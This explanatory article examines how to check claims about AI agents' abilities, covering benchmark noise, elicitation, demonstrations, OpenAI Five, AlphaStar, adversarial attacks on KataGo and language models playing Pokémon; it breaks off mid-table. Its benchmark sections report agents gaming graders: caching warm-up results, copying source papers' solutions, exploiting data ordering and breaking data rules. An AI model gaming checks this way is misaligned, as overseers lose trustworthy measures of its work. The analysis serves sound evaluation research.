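# Checking claims about what AI agents can do: games, demonstrations and benchmarks

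## What a capability claim says and how it can be checked

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take many actions in a row towards a goal, using software tools or the controls of a game. Companies and researchers announce what their agents can do by showing a won game, a finished piece of software or a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. They often claim more than they have shown. For example, a model answers difficult multiple-choice science questions, and its developer describes this as graduate-level reasoning. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), warns that such claims already influence regulation and investment. It proposes asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

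For an agent those questions are harder than they look, because an agent has several parts and a tester can change most of them. A few terms keep the parts separate:

- The model is the trained network itself, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.
- The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that decides what it sees, remembers and can do. Claude Code is a harness that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer.
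- The agent is the model and harness working together, so Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is one agent and Opus 4.5 in some other harness is a different one.
- The grader is the program or person that decides whether a task was done. On coding benchmarks it is often a set of automatic tests that the repaired program has to pass.
- Contamination means that test tasks or their answers were in the model's training data, as when a model has already read the very repair that a benchmark asks it to write.
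- Held-out tasks are tasks that the testers keep from the developers and, as far as possible, from the training data; an exam set from unpublished problems is an example.
- Elicitation is the effort someone makes to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings. Letting a model work ten times as long on a mathematics problem is elicitation.

A model's score depends partly on the harness. One model has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, because testers ran the model with different harness settings.

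### One run, a success rate, a general ability

Announcements conflate three claims: that the system succeeded in this run, that it usually succeeds at such tasks under these conditions, and that it has a general ability.

To check a claim about one run, a checker has to read a complete record of the run and inspect the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the run. For example, an agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The checker also has to know who chose the task and whether anyone helped the agent. Sometimes this evidence is enough. If an agent finds a correct proof of an open conjecture, the proof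 is correct no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

A claim about a success rate needs many runs, under stated conditions, with every result counted. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance affects the score from a single run. They tested agents built from three models and two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, running it ten times at each of two settings. The same agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. An improvement of two or three points on a single run may therefore be due to chance.

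In their results for individual tasks, one agent, using a fairly small open model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average first try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance, five independent tries would have solved about 88% of them at least once and fewer than 1% every time. So the agent was almost certain to solve some tasks and very unlikely to solve others, and the 34.4% is an average over that mix. A different mix of tasks could give the same agent a different rate.

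The phrase "under these conditions" also matters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the agents' tools fail at random. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Surprisingly, most coped well with broken tools, while many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the period, though the study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

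Another condition is the period the test data comes from. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, then scored the results on a million flights that no agent had seen. On flights from the following year, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain. Held-out data guards against memorised answers, but it does not show that a result will hold in circumstances the test didn't sample.

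The claim to a general ability is the hardest to support. The Stanford brief separates a criterion, which a test can measure directly (how often does the model add correctly?), from a construct such as "reasoning" or "intelligence", which nobody can measure directly. Success on a benchmark always fits more than one construct. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions when given the relevant texts. It may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text in front of it, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Each explanation fits the test results, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. Adding more questions of the same sort would not show which explanation is right. Vendors of legal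 research tools cited the way they had built them to advertise them as free of invented content, but a later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found such content in more than 17% of queries.

There is some evidence that benchmark labels are less informative than they seem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Two benchmarks with different ability labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, agree about as closely as two with the same label. This could mean that the benchmarks all measure one broad factor, or that the labels are loose. Either way, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence for reasoning in particular.

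The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". On this account, a single result can't settle the claim, because a success may be luck and a failure may mean that the test never got the model to try. The most useful evidence comes from new tasks that differ from the old ones in ways that shouldn't matter if the model has the claimed ability.

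### What a filmed success is worth

A demonstration is one or a few runs, chosen by whoever shows them. Suppose a system succeeds 15% of the time, and its makers try it on 20 independent tasks. They will have three successes on average, and the chance that they have at least one to film is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. Devin, announced in 2024 as an AI software engineer, had this success rate when outsiders tried it, completing 3 of 20 tasks.

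A system that succeeds 95% of the time would also yield a film, practically always, so the existence of the film hardly helps a viewer tell the two systems apart. Had the makers named one task in advance and run it once in public, a success would have been about six times as likely from the better system. It takes no dishonesty to produce a misleading film. The makers only have to leave out the number of attempts. (The calculation does assume that the tasks are independent. If one weakness sinks many of them together, the chance of having anything to film is lower.)

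Choosing the best run can also favour runs that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that in 10 of 312 runs the agent's program broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation. Those 10 runs included the seven with the highest scores.

### When a score stands for an ability

A benchmark removes the choice of what to film, provided its users report all the tasks. It leaves open whether the points come from the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, treat a benchmark as a procedure with four parts:

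- the environment, meaning the files, programs and websites among which the agent works;
- the information flow, which covers everything the agent can find out there, including feedback on its attempts;
- the scoring function, which turns the result into points;
- the verification mechanism, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the points in a way that fits the claim.

Scoring measures a result, while verification checks that it was achieved within the rules. In a marathon, a stopwatch at the finish records a runner's time, and officials along the route check that the runner covers the course on foot.

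The researchers therefore propose a condition called protocol validity, under which a score supports a claim about an ability only if the ability is necessary for success. If an agent can reach the same score in another way, the score alone does not show which way it used. One of their constructed cases is a benchmark that timed an algorithm by running the code once as a warm-up and then timing a second run on the same inputs. An agent wrote code that stored its answers during the warm-up, so the benchmark timed only the lookup, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. The scoring function worked perfectly, but the environment kept its memory between the two runs, the information flow revealed the measured inputs early, and no step verified that any calculation had taken place.

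A shortcut in a benchmark does not by itself invalidate a result, so Shao and colleagues also require evidence that the agent exploited it and that the score is misleading as a result. Where they have a score for the same task without the shortcut, they subtract it from the score with the shortcut and call the difference the mislead gap. In one task, the agent had to work out from data which variables cause which others, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, a gap of 0.621. The five cases with a usable comparison had gaps from 0.447 to 1.00, with the largest for an empty submission that received full marks.

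How common this is depends on the benchmark. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, the audit flagged 331 of 494 passing runs, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Several other benchmarks had no flagged runs. The judge in this audit was a language model. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, it missed about a quarter of the copying and wrongly flagged two runs, so the count for that benchmark may be too low. The five gaps show how large the distortion can get, but they are weak evidence about the typical benchmark.

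Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set a stricter standard. A task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested, and the grader's verdict should match real success. τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, failed the "only if" requirement. Some of its airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the right response was to refuse. An agent that returned empty answers passed these tasks, scored 38% overall, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model.

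### Tests that make a system look weaker than it is

An agent can also have the ability and still lose points. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model when a strong model makes many attempts and fails them all.

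Limits on time and money can also lower a score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. Going from one million to ten million tokens per attempt added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert questions from many fields, rose by about as much when the budget was raised beyond its usual level. The extra budget added almost nothing on a medical benchmark and one of the coding benchmarks. These gains need careful interpretation because the models could submit repeatedly and needed only one correct submission for credit, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right. On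 Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Generous elicitation measures what a model can achieve, which may be well above what a user gets in ordinary use.

A genuine success shows that a system can do the task at least sometimes, while a failure shows only that the model did not do it in this harness with this budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, makes the general point that a statement about what a model can do is a statement about a test configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited the capability.

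### Ways of checking a claim

An independent check is a test that is run or judged by someone who did not make the claim and does not gain from it. There are several kinds of independent check, which test different parts of a claim.

- Re-running the system shows how often a success comes back. It requires access, and a company can change a model on its own servers between the announcement and the re-run.
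- Inspecting the product means reading the code, compiling the program or replaying the game. The checker does not need the agent at all. This exposes successes that exist only in the announcement, but it cannot supply a success rate.
- New tasks test for contamination and for how far an ability stretches. A drop in the score is hard to interpret unless the new tasks are about as difficult as the old ones.
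- An opponent searching for weaknesses looks for the one situation that a system handles badly, which an average over ordinary opponents can hide. Finding it refutes a claim that nobody can beat the system. Not finding it means little unless the search was long and the opponent skilled.
- Expert judgement is the usual recourse where no program can grade the work, for example on whether a scientific result is new or whether code is fit to maintain. It is slow and expensive, and experts disagree.
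- Formal proof applies mainly to mathematics and to some software. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its own language, settles whether the proof is correct. People still have to make sure that the formal statement says what the original problem asked, and to search the literature for an earlier solution.

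## Matches against champions in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Go

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI Five played Dota 2 against professionals, and DeepMind's AlphaStar did the same in StarCraft II. Both agents won matches under conditions that differed from the ordinary game, and both companies then let many more people play against them. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion in 2016, which seemed to settle whether a program could outplay the best humans. In 2022, a group of independent researchers looked for a way to beat the strongest public Go program and found one that a person can learn. Each of these systems learned only one game, unlike the language models that play games today.

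### OpenAI Five and its public Arena

Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, with each player controlling one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the opposing team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. The network learned over ten months by playing against itself, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

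It never played the full game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list what OpenAI left out or arranged differently:

- Players chose from 17 heroes instead of 117.
- OpenAI removed four items that let a player control several units at once (Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon).
- Hand-written rules decided in which order heroes bought items and learned abilities, which items they kept in reserve, and what the courier did.
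- The agent received the state of the game as numbers instead of a picture. At every step it got everything that its team could see, while a human has to click around the map to find the same information.

The agent reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, while people take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests of visual reaction time. Berner and colleagues believe that differences between what the agent and human players could see did not bias the comparison much.

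The limit on heroes probably mattered more. OpenAI (2019) reports that it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The agent played them about as well as a human at the 95th percentile, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool. Berner and colleagues also found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than training with 17, and they suggest that an agent with the larger pool could become as strong with about 20% more training. But that experiment covered only the early part of training, while the attempt with 25 heroes fell short at a much higher level of skill. It is hard to know whether OpenAI Five could have beaten champions at the full game.

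The paper's list of major matches includes the agent's defeats in August 2018, when it lost two of three private games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both its games at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI kept training the agent, and from October 2018 to April 2019 it won all twelve listed games against professional teams. OpenAI credits these wins to eight times as much training compute. The last two were on 13 April against OG, the reigning world champions. OG had chosen its heroes to exploit the agent's supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*.

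A system with an even chance in each game would win two games out of two a quarter of the time, so the result against OG alone is thin evidence of superiority. Twelve wins in a row are much stronger evidence, since an evenly matched system would manage that about once in 4,000 tries. (The rules and the agent changed between those matches, and most of the opponents were not world champions.)

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that one show match does not prove the agent could cope with everything people might try. OpenAI therefore let anyone play it online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in the OpenAI Five Arena. The agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%, losing 42 games to 29 different teams. OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some right after heroes were chosen. Without those games, the agent still won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

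Later accounts misreported the result. Even Berner and colleagues write at one point that the agent beat 99.4% of human players, when it actually won 99.4% of games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gave the 99.4% alongside the 4,075 completed wins, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported the agent's 42 lost games as 42 winning teams.

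People needed 459 games to get their first win. After that, one team won ten games in a row, and ONE Esports described how. Its players avoided the big group fights the agent relied on, and instead spread out along the map's three lanes and attacked buildings. They intercepted the agent's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that march on the enemy base, because buildings are much harder to damage while no enemy creeps are near. They also used invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to strike and escape. The team had bought items for destroying buildings, and the agent did not react fast enough to defend its ancient once it was exposed.

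The day after the match against OG, Irpan (2019) had written that he fully expected somebody to find a trick strategy that the agent would struggle with. WIN.gg adds that OpenAI Five did not learn during the Arena, so a plan that worked once could work again. Ten games are almost a quarter of all the agent's losses. The 99.4% win rate is an average over everyone who played, so it is a poor guide to how the agent would do against teams that knew this plan.

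Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, conceded that the scripted parts were a clear weakness that training would not fix, though he thought the agent could still learn to handle invisibility. He told GamesBeat that nobody had found the easy exploits common in hand-programmed bots, and that this gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be robust and hard to subvert. The skill of the 115 players who beat the agent supports his conclusion, as they were very good and most held the game's highest rank. But the search for exploits had lasted four days, and OpenAI switched the agent off on 22 April.

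OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch in two months, and it won more than 98% of its games against the old one. But the last major match listed against people was the one with OG, so the improvement is known only from games between machines.

### AlphaStar: ten wins, a loss and an anonymous test

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who each build an economy and an army and command both in real time. In December 2018 AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, and won all ten. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), published in Nature that November, gives a fuller account of the conditions.

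The December version could take in every area visible to its units at once, while a human sees one screenful and has to move the view around. It also had a looser limit on how often it could act than later versions did. It played only one of the game's three races, on a single map, and TLO did not play his usual race.

Players and commentators disputed whether this was a fair contest. StarCraft rewards quick, exact control as well as planning, so a program that can manage fights in several places without moving its view may win with a mediocre plan. The 10–0 score fits that explanation as well as superior strategy. Vinyals and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that the game was designed with human limits in mind and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game.

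DeepMind then tried a prototype that had to use a camera, and it lost a live game to MaNa. One game with an early version cannot show how many of the ten wins depended on the wider view, but in a later comparison of simpler agents, using the camera did lower performance. Tightening the limit on how often the agents could act also made them weaker, as expected, but so did loosening it, possibly because the agents then spent their training on fine control instead of varied strategies.

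For the next test, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and with Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar had to move a camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. About 110 milliseconds passed between a frame and the agent's response to it. The agent also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice something unexpected. In those games, it averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players.

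AlphaStar could still aim at points outside its camera view more accurately than a human can, and its input included facts that a human has to remember or infer, such as an enemy unit's upgrades. Counting actions also does not measure how precise each one is. TLO wrote that the new version felt very fair and that its control, though excellent, did not feel superhuman. He had played the earlier version, so he was in a good position to compare them, but he was also part of the team and an author of the paper, so his statement is not an independent check.

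The test was more independent. AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's official online service, which chose the opponents and maps. It used anonymous accounts and met only players who had agreed to take part in the experiment, as most had. DeepMind (2019) published replays of all the games and described the maps and conditions as the same ones that human players get, which is close to accurate. Blizzard had changed the set of maps shortly before the test, so AlphaStar played only on the four out of seven that it had trained on, but humans may also narrow their choice to four.

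After 30 games with each race, the final version of AlphaStar had ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at the level of Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, which leaves about 180 players in the top 0.2%. TLO's rating was 6,336. Under the paper's rating formula, 30 evenly matched games determine a rating only to within about 250 points in either direction, so the gap between AlphaStar's Protoss rating and TLO's is too small to show which was stronger.

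The ladder test confirmed that AlphaStar could play at a professional level, with all three races and without the December version's advantages. It did not support the impression from the first match that professionals had no chance against it.

Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test could not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they could not prepare for it. The researchers ended the test of an intermediate version early because it was no longer anonymous.

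### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a free Go program that many professionals use for practice and analysis. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

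Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing themselves, but the adversary played a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and the adversary trained only on its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. Because the adversary started with random moves and would have lost every game, the researchers first matched it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to later versions, and then to versions with more search. They could feed positions to KataGo's network but could not look inside it, and the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

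The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed too, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. This arguably exploits a technicality rather than beating KataGo at Go, so the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. With that rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

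The researchers repeated the training against this repaired KataGo and got an adversary that used a different method. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo, without the added rule, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

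The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop. KataGo does not detect that the whole loop is in danger and lets the adversary capture it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often this estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

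The adversary still loses to amateurs, who would have no chance of beating KataGo in a normal game. The researchers could therefore tell that it had found a specific weakness in KataGo and had not simply become a better player.

An expert Go player on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy himself. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone unconnected with the research. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent, human or machine. These wins show that the attack does not depend on access to KataGo's network. David Wu, KataGo's developer, confirmed the weakness, and others have since used the method against several other strong Go programs.

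### How far the repairs held

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the old adversary had almost stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring attack.

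Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's approach, which he had continued and extended. The second took nine rounds, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network's design caused the mistake. They trained new adversaries against each defence and counted wins.

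| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, with Wu's defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program, attacked without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with Wu's defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, with a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
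| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

No defence in the table held against every new attack. The rows do not form a trend, because the adversaries differ in method and in how long they trained. Most of the successful adversaries used another version of the ring, with a different size or different stones inside it. These variations hardly matter to a person, and a novice can learn to avoid all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise the particular rings it had encountered. The attack that used no ring tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing.

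KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's type of network evaluates whether a group is safe by a local method, which fails on large groups. But the vision transformer, a different type of network, makes the same mistake, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter a ring, and so never learn that it misjudges them.

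Still, the defences helped. Stopping any one fixed adversary took little computing, and the defences generally made attacks take more. After the nine rounds, the separate adversary that won 81% at 512 visits barely won at 4,096. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that far more training of this sort would make exploiting KataGo require too much computing, and Tseng and colleagues also think a large enough collection of attacks might do it. But in the arms race Tseng and colleagues ran, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A human expert could still carry out several of the attacks by hand.

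### Average strength and worst-case strength

These results are easier to compare if we separate average strength from worst-case strength. Let w(o) be the chance that a system beats opponent o, and let p(o) be the share of its games played against o. Its average strength is the sum of p(o) × w(o) over all opponents, and its worst-case strength is its lowest w(o) against any opponent. KataGo at 4,096 visits would beat practically every human who plays ordinary Go, so its average strength against people is close to 100%. Its worst-case strength is at most 2.7%, because one opponent beats it in 97.3% of games.

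If one of the 3,193 teams in the Arena had found a way to win every game, and all teams had played equally often, OpenAI Five's win rate would have dropped by only 0.03 percentage points. A ladder rating is just as insensitive to a single dangerous opponent. It also ranks all players on one scale, which implies that a player who beats someone higher up should also beat those lower down. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so no single rating can describe its results.

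Go also suggests how hard it can be to find a serious weakness. People had played and studied KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program found it. Four days of the Arena are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI Five had no serious weakness, and Brockman's hope about future systems went well beyond that evidence. The evidence for AlphaStar has the same gap. Its training included special opponents meant to find flaws in the main agents, which may have made it more robust than a program that learns by self-play alone, but the ladder test was not designed to check this.

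The original claims still hold. OpenAI said that its agent was the first to beat world champions at an esports game, and it was, under rules that the company published. AlphaStar did reach Grandmaster level, as DeepMind said, according to Blizzard's rating system. KataGo is superhuman in the sense most people gave the word before 2022. The Go research refutes only the stronger claim that no human can beat it.

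The importance of the stronger reading depends on how the program is used. It matters little to someone who wants a practice partner if KataGo misjudges rings. The stronger reading would matter much more for a system that faces people who profit from its mistakes, such as automated trading, an example Wang and colleagues mention. Human champions have weaknesses too, but a champion who loses to a trick will usually be ready for it the next time, while the frozen KataGo in these experiments and OpenAI Five in the Arena could lose to the same trick repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest one possible remedy, which is to use programs that keep learning while someone attacks them.

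### Skill at one game and general ability

The companies also hoped their work would be useful beyond games. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that it hoped systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". After a public match that August, it called its agent a step towards AI that can handle the complexity and uncertainty of the real world.

A claim that these systems are general could refer to the trained agents or to the methods that produced them. The agents were narrow. OpenAI Five could not play 100 of Dota 2's heroes, or any other game, and DeepMind trained a separate AlphaStar agent for each race. There is better evidence that the methods are general. OpenAI used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, and Vinyals and colleagues argue that much of their approach would carry over to other problems. But a win over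 OG is evidence only about Dota 2 with 17 heroes, so support for the wider claim about the methods has to come from the other tasks.

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed that Grok 5 play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. According to GameRevolution, Musk said that Grok 5 was designed to play any game just by reading the instructions. Under his conditions, the model could look at the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision would, and could not react or click faster than a human.

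These conditions directly address the AlphaStar dispute, and they are stricter than DeepMind's in requiring Grok to interpret an image on a screen. AlphaStar's "camera" was the movable view inside the game, and the agent still received its information as lists of units. The conditions do not prevent xAI from training Grok on League of Legends beforehand, in which case a win would not show that it can pick up any game from the instructions. They also do not specify the number of games or whether the human team may practise against Grok first. Without such practice, the match would reveal little about Grok's worst-case strength.

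Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, replied that they should discuss it. No date was set at the time. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5, but the new model described that September in Allan's *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (2026) was Grok 4.7. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports that the match has taken place.

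## Language models playing Pokémon

Earlier systems were trained for a single game, but in 2025 AI companies turned to Pokémon to show what general language models could do. In these role-playing games, the player walks from town to town, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, then faces the final champions. A person needs about 25 hours to finish the main story. Losing a battle doesn't end the game, because the player goes back to heal and can try again. A patient player can therefore get a long way by trial and error, so the number of steps a model took is often more informative than the fact that it finished.

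### Claude against Gemini

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) used Pokémon Red to show the progress of a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins, while the new model won three badges. Anthropic had given the new model a basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. According to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, Anthropic had not trained Claude to play the game, though the model could name the gym leaders in order. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream of the model's attempts.

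Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started a similar stream in March with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. In April, Google product lead Logan Kilpatrick posted that Gemini had won its fifth badge and the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness" (quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*). Gemini finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours, and Google's chief executive celebrated the win on X. According to Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a second run, begun on 22 May, took 406.5 hours.

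*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) compared the two models' streams in April. Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game after about 68,000 actions as Claude was after 215,000. But the models had different help, so their progress alone doesn't show which was the better player.

| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate grid and colours for where the character can walk | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed text labels |
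| Map | No map of the wider area | A text map that fills in as the agent explores |
| Pathfinding | A tool that walks to a chosen point on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that works out a route |
| Changes | Mostly before the stream began | Repeatedly during the first run |

Both harnesses also supplied facts from the game's memory, periodically summarised the history, and used a second copy of the model as a critic. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool. A reader objected that Claude's tool could only plan routes to points already on the screen, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map.

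The text labels and the map mattered because both models were bad at reading the screen. Zhang removed the images for part of the first run, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model played about as well without them. Gemini was playing mostly from text that the harness extracted from the game.

Zhang himself rejected the comparison. On his stream's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, since Claude and Gemini had different tools and received different information. He thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

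He also kept changing the harness as Gemini ran into trouble. He maintained that these were general improvements, apart from one hint about a character to whom the player must talk twice because of a bug. Bradshaw reports another intervention, in which Zhang told Gemini to stay on one floor of a maze and solve it. (Gemini left the floor anyway.)

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the second run, because Zhang finalized the harness before it began. But he had developed that harness on the same game. One of its tools, another copy of Gemini with instructions for boulder puzzles, existed because of a particular cave near the end of the game. The second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so we can't tell how much the model and the harness each contributed to halving the time.

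Two tests from 2025 each ran several models in one setup. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous friend of Bradshaw's, describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in substantially the same harness. All three usually mistook a bed or a plant in the first room for the stairs and wandered for 50 to 70 actions. The friend was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. In the benchmark *Orak* (2025), however, Gemini scored 83.3 on Pokémon Red and Claude 3.7 scored 63.9. Gemini may well have been the better player, but no one could tell that from the streams.

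Nobody turned the full game into a proper benchmark, mostly for practical reasons. One attempt took weeks, and luck made a large difference. Gemini once failed an important area because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item, and Claude's time to get out of one cave, Mt. Moon, varied wildly between attempts. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models. Cost was also an obstacle, because the developers of the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams each had free use of only one company's models.

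### A shared test

Pokémon games are long, so Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tested only the beginning of one in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. They ran a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in the second half of 2025 and published the results in March 2026. In one half of the competition, agents played Pokémon Emerald until they beat the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while a model was thinking, so slow models lost time.

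The organisers also ran five leading models in their own harness, which included a pathfinding tool, a route plan, and helper agents for battles and puzzles.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
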